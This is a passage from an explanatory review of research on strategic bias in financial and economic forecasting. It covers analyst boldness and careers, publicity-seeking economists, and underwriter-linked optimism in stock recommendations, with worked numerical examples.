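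Marcelino's master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (2015), repeated the exercise on I/B/E/S forecasts made from 1983 to 2013 by roughly 18,500 analysts at about 850 firms. About 345 analysts left the database each year, while only about 33 moved up to a large firm (one with at least 25 analysts) and about 29 moved down to a smaller one. Bold analysts were again more likely to leave than equally accurate analysts who stayed near the consensus, and the difference was again smaller for more experienced analysts. The effects were smaller than in earlier research and weakened after 2003.

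Leaving the database is an imperfect measure of losing a job. Marcelino counts an analyst as terminated if the forecasts stop, which also happens when the analyst moves to a firm outside I/B/E/S or the firm stops supplying its forecasts. If bold analysts are more likely to get offers from hedge funds, for example, some of the apparent penalty for boldness reflects moves to better jobs. But inaccurate analysts are also more likely to leave, which makes it unlikely that most departures are such moves.

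The direction of a forecast matters as well as its distance from the consensus. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus made better career moves than equally accurate colleagues.

### The best and the worst take risks

An analyst's standing also depends on recent performance relative to other analysts, which Clarke and Subramanian (2006) studied in *Dynamic forecasting behavior by analysts*. In the working-paper version, Subramanian and Clarke (2004) report that analysts who had done much better or much worse than their peers published bolder forecasts than those in the middle, a roughly U-shaped relationship.

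Their explanation rests on analysts' pay, which rises faster and faster with reputation and so makes gambling attractive. In an invented example, an analyst earns $200,000 with a weak reputation, $300,000 with an average one and $800,000 with a strong one. An even chance of ending up weak or strong pays $500,000 on average, so an analyst who cared only about money would rather gamble than remain average. The risk of losing the job discourages gambling most among analysts in the middle, who could be dismissed after one bad gamble. A top analyst can survive a bad miss, while one near the bottom will probably be dismissed anyway unless something remarkable happens, and so has little to lose from a long shot.

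The worst performers' gambles are easier to see within a single year. Yin and Zhang studied forecasts from 1991 to 2007 and treated analysts as contestants in two tournaments, one for *Institutional Investor*'s All-Star ranking and the other inside their own firm. Analysts who were behind partway through the year increased their boldness more than those who were ahead. The effect was stronger near the end of the tournament and among inexperienced analysts. Changes in boldness were also less informative when they came from analysts who were behind, as one would expect if many of them were gambling.

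Inexperienced analysts stay closer to the consensus on average, but those who have fallen behind are the quickest to abandon it. Knowing how a junior analyst has performed that year would therefore probably help a reader interpret a bold forecast from them.

### Why bold analysts are often right

Lamont's bold economists were less accurate than their colleagues, but Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold earnings forecasts by US stock analysts between 1989 and 1998 were more accurate than herding ones. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience and worked for a large brokerage, and less likely if they followed many industries.

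Part of the disagreement is over what counts as bold. Lamont measured distance from the consensus. Clement and Tse look at the direction in which an analyst revises. They call a new forecast bold if it is above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and call it herding if it lies between the two. Suppose the consensus for a company's profit is $2.00 a share:

| Old forecast | New forecast | Distance from consensus | Clement and Tse's label |
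|---|---|---|---|
| $2.05 | $2.10 | $0.10 | bold |
| $1.95 | $2.10 | $0.10 | bold |
| $2.40 | $2.20 | $0.20 | herding |

The herding forecast here is further from the consensus than either bold forecast. The label also doesn't show that anyone is hiding a belief.

The difference in definitions is probably only part of the explanation. An economist who predicts 3 percent growth when the consensus is 2 percent will beat the consensus only if growth exceeds 2.5 percent, the midpoint. Regularly beating the consensus this way takes information that other forecasters lack. Mitchell and Pearce think professional economists almost certainly have access to the same economic data. Stock analysts, by contrast, can learn things from a company's managers that their rivals don't know.

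Timing also helps analysts. The economists in a year-end survey all forecast at about the same time, whereas the consensus for a company's profit mixes new forecasts with some that may be months old. An analyst who reacts first to bad news will look bold for a while and then turn out to be right. Clement and Tse found that the size of a revision predicted the remaining error more strongly for herding revisions than for bold ones. This suggests that the herding analysts had revised too little and left out some of their information.

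Audiences can also judge analysts much sooner. The analysts in Marcelino's data each followed about ten companies a year, so a client can check one analyst's forecasts against about ten annual profits. A *Business Week* economist's growth forecast can be checked against only one outcome a year. The ten profits amount to fewer than ten independent tests, because companies in the same industry tend to surprise everybody in the same direction. Even so, audiences will catch an analyst who makes bold forecasts for show sooner than they catch an economist who does the same.

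An analyst whose bold forecasts are accurate may still be exaggerating. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average give their private information more weight than is best for accuracy, and that they do so more when they stand to gain more from it. This is compatible with Clement and Tse's result, because an exaggerated forecast can still be more accurate than a herding one. In the previous section's example, the exaggerated contest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the honest forecast and 0.75 for the herding one.

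### Survivors, learning and job security

Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues (2004) also found that more experienced analysts forecast earnings more accurately. Among analysts, then, experience, accuracy and boldness tend to go together. This could happen in at least three ways, which have different implications for strategic bias.

Survivorship could produce the whole pattern even if no individual analyst became bolder. Suppose that half of 100 new analysts are skilled and bold, the other half are unskilled and cautious, and 10 percent of the skilled and 30 percent of the unskilled leave each year. After five years about 30 skilled analysts and 8 unskilled ones remain, so the bold share has risen from 50 to 78 percent. Since inaccurate analysts do leave sooner, this must happen to some extent. But the extra penalty for boldness has the opposite effect, because it removes bold beginners who were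 no less accurate than the cautious ones who stayed. Survivorship therefore makes veterans bolder only if the removal of inaccurate analysts outweighs the removal of bold ones.

Analysts may also learn how good they are. Benchimol and colleagues include a simple model in which a forecaster gradually discovers how reliable her private signal is. Suppose the signal is as precise as the public information, but she at first believes it is only half as precise. She then gives it a weight of one third. As she learns, the weight rises to one half and her expected squared error falls from 0.56 to 0.50. She becomes bolder and more accurate while reporting her honest forecast throughout. A forecaster who starts out overconfident, with a weight of two thirds, also becomes more accurate as he learns, but less bold.

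In this model, forecasters become more accurate with experience, whether they grow bolder or more cautious. This fits the analysts well but Lamont's founders poorly, because their forecasts became less accurate as they grew bolder, and learning about one's own ability should not reduce accuracy.

Job security is the only one of the three explanations that involves strategic bias. On this explanation, young analysts know more than they publish, and they publish more of it once a bold forecast is less likely to get them fired. The best evidence for it is the penalty for boldness that Hong and colleagues measured with accuracy held constant, since neither learning nor survivorship would give employers a reason to punish boldness itself. This is not proof, because an employer who reads a young analyst's reasoning may be able to tell a lucky guess from a good argument, and may dismiss the analyst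 for bad judgement that does not yet show in the accuracy figures.

Marcelino's results suggest two further checks. All-Stars were less likely than other analysts to lose their jobs after performing poorly, so an analyst who wins a place in the ranking should become bolder soon afterwards, even without gaining experience or skill. And if fear of dismissal keeps young analysts near the consensus, they should have moved further from it after 2003, when the penalty for boldness shrank.

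## Publicity and contrarian calls in economic surveys

Early-career stock analysts may hide bold views for fear of dismissal, but business economists can be tempted to stand out, because a forecast like everyone else's brings their firm no attention. Laster and colleagues modelled economists whose employers pay them for attracting attention as well as for accuracy, and compared the model's predictions with twenty years of *Blue Chip* forecasts.

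### A prize that winners must share

In the model, all forecasters agree on how likely each growth rate is, and each can see what the others are forecasting. The expected wage from publishing the number x is

base pay − s × (μ − x)² + b × P × f(x) / n(x)

μ is the growth rate that everyone expects on average, f(x) is the probability that forecast x is correct, and n(x) is the number of forecasters who choose x. P is the value of the publicity for naming the right number, b is the share of that value that goes into the forecaster's pay, and s is the penalty for squared error.

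If b is zero, forecasters care only about accuracy, and they all publish μ. If s is zero, they care only about publicity, and each looks for the number with the highest probability of being correct divided by the number of forecasters already publishing it.

Suppose that 100 forecasters compete for a prize of $1 million (b × P), and that growth can take five values:

| Growth | Probability | Forecasters if only accuracy counts | If both count | If only publicity counts |
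|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 1% | 20% | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| 2% | 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 3% | 20% | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| 4% | 10% | 0 | 3 | 10 |

If all 100 forecasters predict 2 percent and there is no penalty for error, each has a 40 percent chance of a $10,000 share, worth $4,000 on average. Anyone who moves alone to 4 percent has a 10 percent chance of the whole million, worth $100,000 on average, so others will follow. They stop moving when every prediction has the same expected payoff, which happens when the number of forecasters at each value is proportional to its probability. The ten people at 4 percent then each have a 10 percent chance of $100,000, and the forty at 2 percent each have a 40 percent chance of $25,000, so everyone in both groups expects $10,000. An eleventh person at 4 percent would expect only about $9,100.

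The "both count" column adds a penalty of $5,000 per squared percentage point. A forecast of 4 percent costs an extra $20,000 on average, so a fourth forecaster who chose it would expect to gain only $5,000, compared with about $6,700 at 2 percent.

A reader of the last column would think the forecasters disagreed deeply, although all 100 believe the same thing. In the general contest model described earlier, by contrast, forecasters have private signals, so part of their disagreement is real. The consensus in this example is still a good forecast, because the high and low numbers balance around 2 percent. When only publicity counts, the average forecast equals expected growth even if the probabilities are lopsided, but Laster and colleagues can show this only for symmetrical probabilities when accuracy counts too.

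Employers probably differ in how much they care about error. A consultant who is penalized little for being wrong will accept sharing an outlying forecast, such as 4 percent, with more rivals than a carmaker's economist will. Consultants would therefore be expected to make the outlying forecasts, and corporate economists the ones near the middle. Researchers can test that prediction without knowing what any forecaster believes.

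### Who strays from the Blue Chip consensus

Laster and colleagues took the forecasts of next year's growth from each December issue of *Blue Chip* between 1976 and 1995, 1,197 forecasts from 129 firms. They expected industrial corporations to stay closest to the consensus, because they use forecasts for planning, and independent forecasters to stray furthest. The averages bear this out:

| Employer | Average distance from consensus (percentage points) |
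|---|---|
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Other | 0.45 |
| Econometric modellers | 0.43 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |

Independents were more than twice as bold as corporate economists, but employer type explained only about 10 percent of the variation in boldness, or 20 percent when combined with the year of the forecast. Most of the variation is between forecasters of the same type, or between one forecaster's predictions in different years, so employer type is a fairly poor guide to how bold a particular forecast is.

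Employer type explained less than 1 percent of the variation in whether a forecast was above or below the consensus. Competition for publicity should produce this result, because a forecast above the consensus that no one else has made is worth as much as an equally likely one below it.

Boldness also seems to have reduced accuracy, since independents had the largest errors of any group. The consensus beat all but one of the 38 long-standing firms, but this is weaker support for the model, because averaging would also cancel the errors of honest forecasters who used different methods.

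### Bond yields, the yen and Japanese growth

Laster and colleagues guessed that accuracy would matter more for numbers on which clients trade, such as bond yields and exchange rates. Mitchell and Pearce found that consultants made bold forecasts of these numbers too. In the *Wall Street Journal* panel, economists whose firms were named after them were 13 to 22 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) further from the average interest rate forecast than other economists, and about 1.7 yen further from the average forecast of the dollar. Bank economists were closer to the average than most.

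Economists at independent firms not named after them were only slightly bolder than the rest, and the difference was statistically significant only for bond yields. That pattern fits Lamont's finding about founders. It also fits a publicity motive, since a winning forecast advertises a firm most directly when the firm bears the forecaster's name. Age mattered much less. Ten more years on the panel were associated with interest rate forecasts only about 4 basis points closer to the average.

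In *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, Ashiya (2009) studied 26 years of economic growth forecasts from 53 Japanese institutions. Ashiya expected research institutes to gain most from publicity, and trading companies, which use forecasts for internal planning, to gain least. In the year-ahead forecasts, research institutes were 0.13 percentage points further from the consensus than other institutions, and trading companies were 0.07 points closer.

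Ashiya argues that the publicity theory needs a second test, because forecasters who seek publicity should be less accurate as well as bolder. Trading companies had significantly smaller errors in their year-ahead forecasts. Research institutes, which should have been the least accurate, had the largest errors, but the difference was only 0.04 points and could easily be chance. Ashiya counts these results as considerable support for the theory, which seems generous. Research institutes were also about 0.18 points more optimistic than the others on average, so some of their distance from the consensus may come from consistent optimism, which competition to make the best forecast does not explain.

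Within every type of institution, bolder forecasts tended to have larger errors, though the link was not always statistically significant. Ashiya takes this as evidence against the idea that economists depart from the consensus because they are justifiably confident in their ability.

### Different employers or different people?

The main objection to the publicity theory is that consultancies and corporations may hire different people or use different models. If several banks bought forecasts from the same modelling firm, for example, their forecasts would cluster for reasons unrelated to pay.

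Different models do not fully explain why the consultants depart from the consensus, though. They see the consensus every month, and an honest forecaster whose unusual model is repeatedly less accurate than the consensus should learn to trust that model less. Honest disagreement is a better explanation if consultancies attract overconfident people who sincerely believe they know better.

Following economists who change employers can help separate their personal boldness from the employer's influence. When Mitchell and Pearce allowed for each economist's own level of boldness, the differences between types of employer were no longer statistically significant. This counts only weakly against the publicity theory, because the test relies on economists who move between types of employer, and they did so only occasionally. Lamont's evidence from 11 founders supports the theory.

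The Livingston Survey provides another reason for doubt. Its forecasts are anonymous, so a bold one cannot bring a forecaster publicity, yet Pons-Novell found that boldness differed between industries there too. Firms may send every survey the same forecasts they give to clients and the press. If they do not, something other than publicity explains some of the difference between industries.

Forecast errors also do not show whether forecasters want publicity or are simply overconfident, since either would move them too far from the consensus. Laster and colleagues discuss a test by Ehrbeck and Waldmann that found forecasters of the Treasury bill rate moving much too far. For every 10 basis points by which a forecaster exceeded the previous month's consensus, the forecast was between 5.6 and 7.9 basis points higher relative to the outcome. Ehrbeck and Waldmann favoured overconfidence, arguing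 that an economist who wanted to look able would not copy the habits of inaccurate forecasters. Laster and colleagues reply that clients remember who was right and pay less attention to forecasting style.

Laster and colleagues rightly call their evidence "necessarily indirect", since they observed neither forecasters' beliefs nor their pay. Direct testimony is rare, but FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) quotes Eric Falkenstein, who once worked in an economics department and concluded that "no one wants to listen to an honest forecaster". He is only one disillusioned insider, but his remark describes the incentive that Laster and colleagues had to assume.

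### When the outliers know something

Bold forecasts sometimes contain information that the consensus lacks. Félix, Kräussl and Stork (2021), in *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises*, studied Bloomberg's surveys of forecasts for 43 regularly published US statistics, such as monthly job numbers and retail sales, from 1997 to 2016. For each release, they calculated the mean forecast minus the median. If nine economists predict 2.0 and one predicts 3.0, the median is 2.0 and the mean is 2.1, so a positive gap shows that the boldest forecasts are above the consensus.

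Félix and colleagues then tested whether the published figure tended to miss the median in the same direction. It did for 93 percent of the statistics, and the relationship was statistically significant for 72 percent. They conclude that some forecasters have private information and that the rewards for publicity encourage them to reveal it through bold calls.

However, honest forecasters with better information would also produce this pattern just by publishing what they believe. It can even arise without private information. Suppose everyone correctly believes that growth has a 60 percent chance of being 2 percent and a 20 percent chance each of being 3 or 4 percent. If forecasters care only about publicity, they will divide in those proportions, giving a median forecast of 2.0 percent and a mean of 2.6. Growth will also average 2.6 percent, so it will exceed the median forecast on average.

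The relationship was stronger for statistics that more economists forecast, and weaker outside the United States. The average US statistic had 44 forecasters, compared with 15 in Britain, 13 in Japan and 9 in continental Europe. The relationship was significant for 44 percent of the statistics in Britain, 13 percent in Japan and 9 percent in continental Europe. Félix and colleagues suggest that forecasters in a larger field try harder to stand out, as in a winner-take-all contest. A simpler explanation is that the gap between mean and median is a noisy measure when only nine people answer, which would weaken any relationship.

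The outliers are also only modestly informative. In later data set aside for testing, a model using the gap and the popularity measure correctly predicted the direction of the surprise about 54 or 55 percent of the time.

### The permanent bull and the permanent bear

In a contest, a bold forecast is rewarded only if it comes true. Laster and colleagues also describe the Rolodex hypothesis, named after the card file in which journalists once kept phone numbers. A reporter who wants both sides of a story needs people who disagree about whether a crash is coming. An economist known for always expecting bad news (a "standing bear") or good news (a "standing bull") will get the call whether or not last year's prediction came true.

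The two publicity motives lead to different patterns of forecasts. An economist trying to be right alone should predict whatever few others are predicting, above the consensus in some years and below it in others, while one with a reputation as a bear has to stay below it every year. The *Blue Chip* finding that employer type hardly affects which side of the consensus forecasters fall on does not rule out the second pattern, because a permanent bull at one consultancy and a permanent bear at another would cancel out in the average.

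Mitchell and Pearce found that individual economists on the *Journal* panel differed systematically in how far above or below the average they forecast, and that independents as a group predicted lower interest rates than the others. A. Gary Shilling, who ran a firm under his own name, made 38 forecasts of the long-term Treasury bond yield that were too low by half a percentage point on average. Bond yields fell from nearly 14 percent to under 4 percent over those two decades, so Shilling was right about the long-run direction, but he still did worse than someone who predicted no change every six months. But James Smith, who spent most of the period at a university, was too low by 0.6 points on average, so economists without a consultancy can also lean persistently in one direction.

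Even so, the standing bulls and bears may have been sincere. If journalists call people who already hold extreme views, the economists in the news will be more extreme than the profession, even when they all say what they believe. The Rolodex hypothesis involves strategic bias only if economists adopt a position or make it more extreme to get the calls, or keep repeating it after they stop believing it.

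Some forecasters are frank about making bold calls. Félix and colleagues quote the economist Harry Dent, who admitted on CNBC in 2016 to missing some calls but added, "I have the guts to make these bold calls". Dent thought economists who hedged were useless.

A probability can help a forecaster avoid blame. FT Alphaville describes a "40 Per Cent Rule", which Nouriel Roubini, the economist nicknamed Dr. Doom, used in 2010 when assessing the chance of a second US recession. Forty percent is high enough for a forecaster to claim credit if the recession comes and low enough to escape blame if it does not. It may also be an honest estimate, and readers cannot tell from a single forecast whether it is.

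Extreme forecasts can be useful even when they are wrong. Laster and colleagues point out that decision makers may want to hear them to understand the risks around the consensus. FT Alphaville makes a similar case for Roubini's 2006 speech to the International Monetary Fund, in which he argued that a housing collapse would spread through the financial system. It holds that his reasoning was valuable whatever happened next, because he showed how one part of the system could damage another.

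### What a famous call is worth

Both kinds of publicity depend on an audience that is impressed by a spectacular success. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from the *Journal* survey to argue that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement.

The earlier example with a public expectation of 2 percent growth shows how this can happen. A careful forecaster gives her private signal half the weight, while an impulsive one publishes the raw signal and has twice the expected squared error. If growth turns out to be 4 percent, a rare boom, the impulsive forecaster had a 38 percent chance of coming within half a point of it, and the careful one had a 16 percent chance. If the panel contains equal numbers of each, about 71 percent of those who came that close are impulsive. When growth is 2 percent, the careful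 forecaster has a 68 percent chance of coming within half a point, while the impulsive one's chance is still 38 percent.

Denrell and Fang tested real forecasts using predictions by about 50 economists in the *Journal* survey from July 2002 to July 2005. According to FT Alphaville, they counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average prediction. Economists with a better record of calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The economist with the most correct extreme calls, and the highest proportion of them, had by far the worst overall record. Denrell (2013) similarly notes in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that an entrepreneur's success with one big idea could be "his one hit among many failures".

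The test on the *Journal* forecasts covered a short period, and the extremes were mild. If the average forecast of inflation is 2.0 percent, an outcome of 2.4 percent counts as extreme. The result also depends on forecasters differing more in judgement than in information, which is more likely among economists than among stock analysts.

Denrell and Fang explain extreme calls as honest mistakes. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang says that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls, and warns that forecasting awards may go to "a procession of cranks". But if audiences reward these calls, careful forecasters have a reason to make them too. That incentive is stronger when people look back only at what forecasters said before a crash, because someone who predicted a crash every year will seem to have a perfect record.

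Political experts show a similar link between prominence and poor judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of predictions from hundreds of experts over about twenty years. In *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005), experts who weighed arguments on both sides tended to be less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand's stronger summary, that better-known and more often quoted experts tend to make less reliable guesses. The correlation with prominence is weak, since balanced thinking accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation, so plenty of careful experts must be well known.

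The worst exaggeration came from experts who were consistently optimistic or pessimistic. In *The Problem with Punditry*, Tetlock reports that "boomsters" gave an average probability of 65 percent to good outcomes that happened 15 percent of the time, while "doomsters" gave 70 percent to bad outcomes that happened 12 percent of the time. He says the media rarely penalise such errors and give more attention to people who claim too much, because a confident story about an oil crisis keeps viewers' attention better than a forecast that little will change.

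Tetlock thinks the influence runs in both directions, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. The exaggerated probabilities are probably mostly sincere, because the experts gave them to a researcher who was scoring their accuracy, and a dramatic number could not bring them publicity there.

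## Banking ties and optimistic stock analysts

An economist can get publicity with a forecast above or below the consensus, but a stock analyst's employer usually gains only from a high forecast, which gives the analyst a partisan motive. Hong and Kubik cite a long line of research finding that analysts' earnings forecasts are too high on average, but it is harder to establish whether the analysts believed them.

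### How a favourable forecast earns money

A company's underwriter is the investment bank that sells its new shares. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, cite surveys of executives whose companies went public in the 1990s. About 75 percent said the bank's research department and the reputation of its analyst were key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. Analysts who helped win such business could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who did not.

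The relationship also tends to last. Lin and McNichols (1998) calculate in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations* that a lead underwriter helped manage 78 percent of the company's later share sales, so a bank that annoyed a client risked losing years of fees. In 1992, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal Morgan Stanley memo that described a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

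Trading commissions also give analysts a reason to be optimistic. Few investors sell short, that is, sell borrowed shares to bet that the price will fall. A negative report therefore interests mainly the clients who already own the stock, while a positive one might lead any client to buy.

### Newly listed companies

Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991, comparing analysts employed by each company's lead underwriter with analysts elsewhere. Underwriters could not comment on a new stock's value for the first 25 days. In the first two months after the sale, lead underwriters' analysts issued 75 buy recommendations, and all other analysts issued 50.

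The table covers all 214 buy recommendations in the first year. Returns are averages, measured against those of companies of similar size.

| | Lead underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Buy recommendations | 112 | 102 |
| Return in the 30 days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Return in the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Return over the following 12 months | −5.3% | +13.1% |

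Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend stocks that had been falling, which is when a client would most want help. Investors may have been a little sceptical of these recommendations, although the difference in three-day returns between them and other analysts' recommendations could be due to chance. Either way, investors were not sceptical enough, because the stocks that other analysts recommended did 18 percentage points better over the following year.

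These returns give no sign that underwriters' analysts knew more than outsiders, even though underwriters study a company closely before selling its shares. Michaely and Womack also looked at 14 large underwriters separately. For 12 of them, the new companies they recommended but had not underwritten did better than their recommended clients, so the banks were not simply bad at picking stocks.

The sample covers only two years of share sales, and returns on new companies vary so much that a few very large gains could distort the averages. But the median returns show a similar gap, at −11.6 percent for the underwriters' recommendations and +3.5 percent for the others.

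### Recommendations, growth and earnings

Lin and McNichols started with 2,400 share sales between 1989 and 1994 by companies whose shares were already traded. Where possible, they matched the lead underwriter's last forecast or recommendation before the sale with one that an unaffiliated analyst made for the same company at about the same time.

| | Lead underwriter's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts |
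|---|---|---|
| Current year's earnings, as a share of the stock price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Next year's earnings, as a share of the stock price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Annual earnings growth over five years | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Rated buy or strong buy | 79.8% | 61.3% |
| Rated hold | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| Rated sell or strong sell | 0.7% | 5.8% |

The two groups made nearly the same earnings forecasts but very different recommendations. Their growth forecasts differed slightly, and the difference was statistically significant for the median but only marginally significant for the average.

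Lin and McNichols observe that analysts with and without banking ties differed most on the predictions that are hardest for readers to check. Readers can check a forecast of this year's profit within months, but they must wait five years to check a five-year growth forecast, and a recommendation often has no date by which it should come true. An analyst who wanted to please a client without damaging a record for accuracy would put the optimism in the recommendation. But sincere analysts might also agree about next year and disagree about the distant future, so this pattern alone does not prove that the optimism was strategic.

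Investors treated a hold rating from an underwriter as bad news. In the year after a share sale, a hold from the lead underwriter's analyst came with a three-day return of about −2.8 percent relative to companies of similar size, compared with about −0.7 percent for a hold from an unaffiliated analyst. Investors apparently suspected that underwriters' analysts said "hold" when they meant "sell".

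After those first three days, Lin and McNichols found no significant difference in returns, for any rating, over periods of up to a year, which conflicts with Michaely and Womack's result. One possible reason is that investors know more about established companies than about new ones. Another is that Lin and McNichols stopped counting returns once an analyst changed or dropped a rating, whereas Michaely and Womack kept counting. An inflated rating does little harm to readers who know how much to discount it.

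Unaffiliated analysts may also have a motive to inflate their ratings. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, point out that an analyst's employer may hope to win business from a company that is not yet a client. If unaffiliated analysts' employers were seeking business from the same companies, those analysts' ratings were inflated too, and comparing them with affiliated analysts understates the effect of banking ties.

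The optimism of underwriters' analysts sometimes extends beyond recommendations to earnings forecasts. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* reports that these analysts were more optimistic in both about companies their banks had underwritten than about other companies.

### Speaking in two tongues

An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both stock recommendations and earnings forecasts. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, use this to separate strategy from honest overoptimism. They look for analysts who give a company an unusually positive recommendation but a relatively low earnings forecast.

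Suppose most analysts expect a company to earn $2.00 a share and rate it a hold. A sincerely optimistic analyst might forecast $2.20 and say "buy". A strategic analyst who privately agrees with the majority might also say "buy", but forecast $1.95. The recommendation encourages small investors to buy and pleases the company's managers. The low forecast gives the managers a target they can beat, and protects the analyst's record with professional investors, who watch earnings forecasts closely.

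Most innocent explanations of optimism fail here because they would raise a company's forecast and its rating together. Overconfidence about the company would have this effect, as would affection for a client or the tendency of banks to win business from companies they admire. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that strategic distortion was common and varied systematically with measures of how far an analyst's incentives diverged from investors' interests.

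A single split of this kind proves little, because an analyst may honestly expect a poor year and still think the share price has fallen too far. But that alone would not obviously explain why the splits follow the analysts' incentives.

The low forecast may not be what the analyst believes, either. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who used this strategy forecast earnings less accurately. If they had inflated only the recommendation, their forecasts should have been no less accurate, so they seem to have shaded the forecasts down as well. Even so, they were more likely to keep their jobs or avoid demotion the next year.

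### What brokerages reward

Hong and Kubik give the fullest account of how optimism affects careers. Their data cover 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerages who forecast the earnings of 8,441 American companies between 1983 and 2000. They had no pay records, so they tracked analysts' moves between the ten or so most prestigious brokerages and the rest, where pay was much lower.

They scored each analyst with at least three years' experience on accuracy and optimism. Accuracy was the analyst's average rank among everyone forecasting the same companies, and optimism was the share of the analyst's forecasts above the consensus. In a typical year, 2.7 percent of these analysts at less prestigious firms moved up to a prestigious one, and 7.8 percent of those at prestigious firms moved down. The table shows how those chances changed for analysts with extreme scores.

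| Analyst's record | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | 52% lower | 62% higher |
| Most accurate tenth | 41% higher | 32% lower* |
| Most optimistic tenth, accuracy held constant | 90% higher | 38% lower |
| Least optimistic tenth, accuracy held constant | 6% lower* | 10% higher* |

*Not statistically significant.

Accuracy helped analysts' careers, contrary to what many critics of Wall Street assumed. But among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic had nearly double the usual chance of promotion to a top firm. Pessimists were not clearly less likely to be promoted than everyone else. That makes sense if brokerages mainly want reports that sell stock, since mildly negative and very negative reports are about equally useless for that.

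Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more for stocks that the employer had underwritten. Among analysts who covered no such stocks, being in the least accurate tenth raised the yearly chance of moving down by about 6 percentage points. That penalty was about 2 points smaller when underwritten stocks made up another 5 percent of an analyst's portfolio. Being highly optimistic lowered the chance of moving down by 1.7 points for analysts with no underwritten stocks, and the same 5 percent increase added about 3 points to that reduction. These two estimated changes are shaky because they are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

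Accuracy seems to have mattered less during the stock boom of the late 1990s. The penalty for being in the least accurate tenth fell from about 8 percentage points before 1996 to less than 5 afterwards. Hong and Kubik cite press reports about Jonathan Cohen, a Merrill Lynch analyst who relied on valuation models and could not accept the figures that internet companies' managers supplied. Cohen left, and the firm hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to use them. Even after the collapse of the stocks Blodget had promoted, Merrill assigned him to cover Microsoft, a coveted job.

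These results show that analysts had a motive to exaggerate, but not that they did. A brokerage could fill its research department with optimistic forecasters by promoting people who were sincerely optimistic. Also, not every analyst can benefit from simply publishing a high number. Hong and Kubik point out that the forecast is part of a longer report, and making an optimistic case convincing takes some skill. Some analysts may also have been too conscientious to try.

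### Forecasts that walk down

Analysts' forecasts of a company's annual profit tend to start too high and fall during the year, often ending just below the figure the company reports. Researchers call this pattern the walk-down. For example, the consensus forecast might be $2.20 a share in January, $2.08 in July and $1.97 just before the announcement. The company then reports $2.00 and so beats expectations.

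Managers have reasons to want forecasts that start high and end low. A high early forecast supports the share price, and a low final one lets them announce earnings that beat it. Analysts may go along in return for information. *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (Lim, 2001) models an analyst who is somewhat optimistic to gain access to managers and may be more accurate as a result.

As an invented example, suppose an analyst without access to a company's managers has a typical error of 20 cents, so the expected squared error is 400. With access, the typical error would be only 15 cents, but the managers will talk only to analysts who add 5 cents to their forecasts. The expected squared error is then 15² + 5² = 250. The padded forecast is more accurate than any honest forecast the analyst could have made without access, but it is still strategically biased, because the analyst's own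 estimate is 5 cents lower.

*The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) tied the pattern more closely to managers' interests. Forecasts were most likely to fall to a beatable level when the company or its managers sold shares after the earnings announcement, and so had the most to gain from a good headline.

Forecasts of national output also tend to start too high and come down, even though no company can cut off an economist for publishing a low one. Pressure from managers therefore cannot be the only cause of walk-downs. Another possible cause is that the risks are lopsided. Suppose growth has an 80 percent chance of being 2.5 percent and a 20 percent chance of being −0.5 percent because of an unforeseeable recession. Forecasters who publish the most likely figure will say 2.5 percent, but growth will average 1.9 percent. In most years they will have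 nothing to revise, and in recession years they will cut their forecasts sharply, so on average the forecasts fall. Company profits have similar risks, since a sudden loss or write-off can be much larger than any pleasant surprise.

This makes the fall in earnings forecasts weak evidence of strategy, but it does not explain why the forecasts end up below the reported profit, or why the undershooting depends on who is about to sell shares. Honest forecasts should approach the outcome without regularly undershooting it. Managers can beat an honest forecast by inflating their reported profit, and Michaely and Womack cite evidence that they do so before share sales. But analysts who saw this happen repeatedly would learn to expect it and raise their final forecasts, unless they had a reason to leave them low.

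The walk-down also helps explain why studies disagree about optimism in earnings forecasts. Hong and Kubik used forecasts made before July, when managers still welcome optimism. An analyst they counted as optimistic could still publish a forecast in December that the company could beat. Lin and McNichols did not separate early forecasts from late ones, so if underwriters' analysts started higher than their rivals and finished lower, the two differences could have cancelled out.

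### Perhaps they meant it

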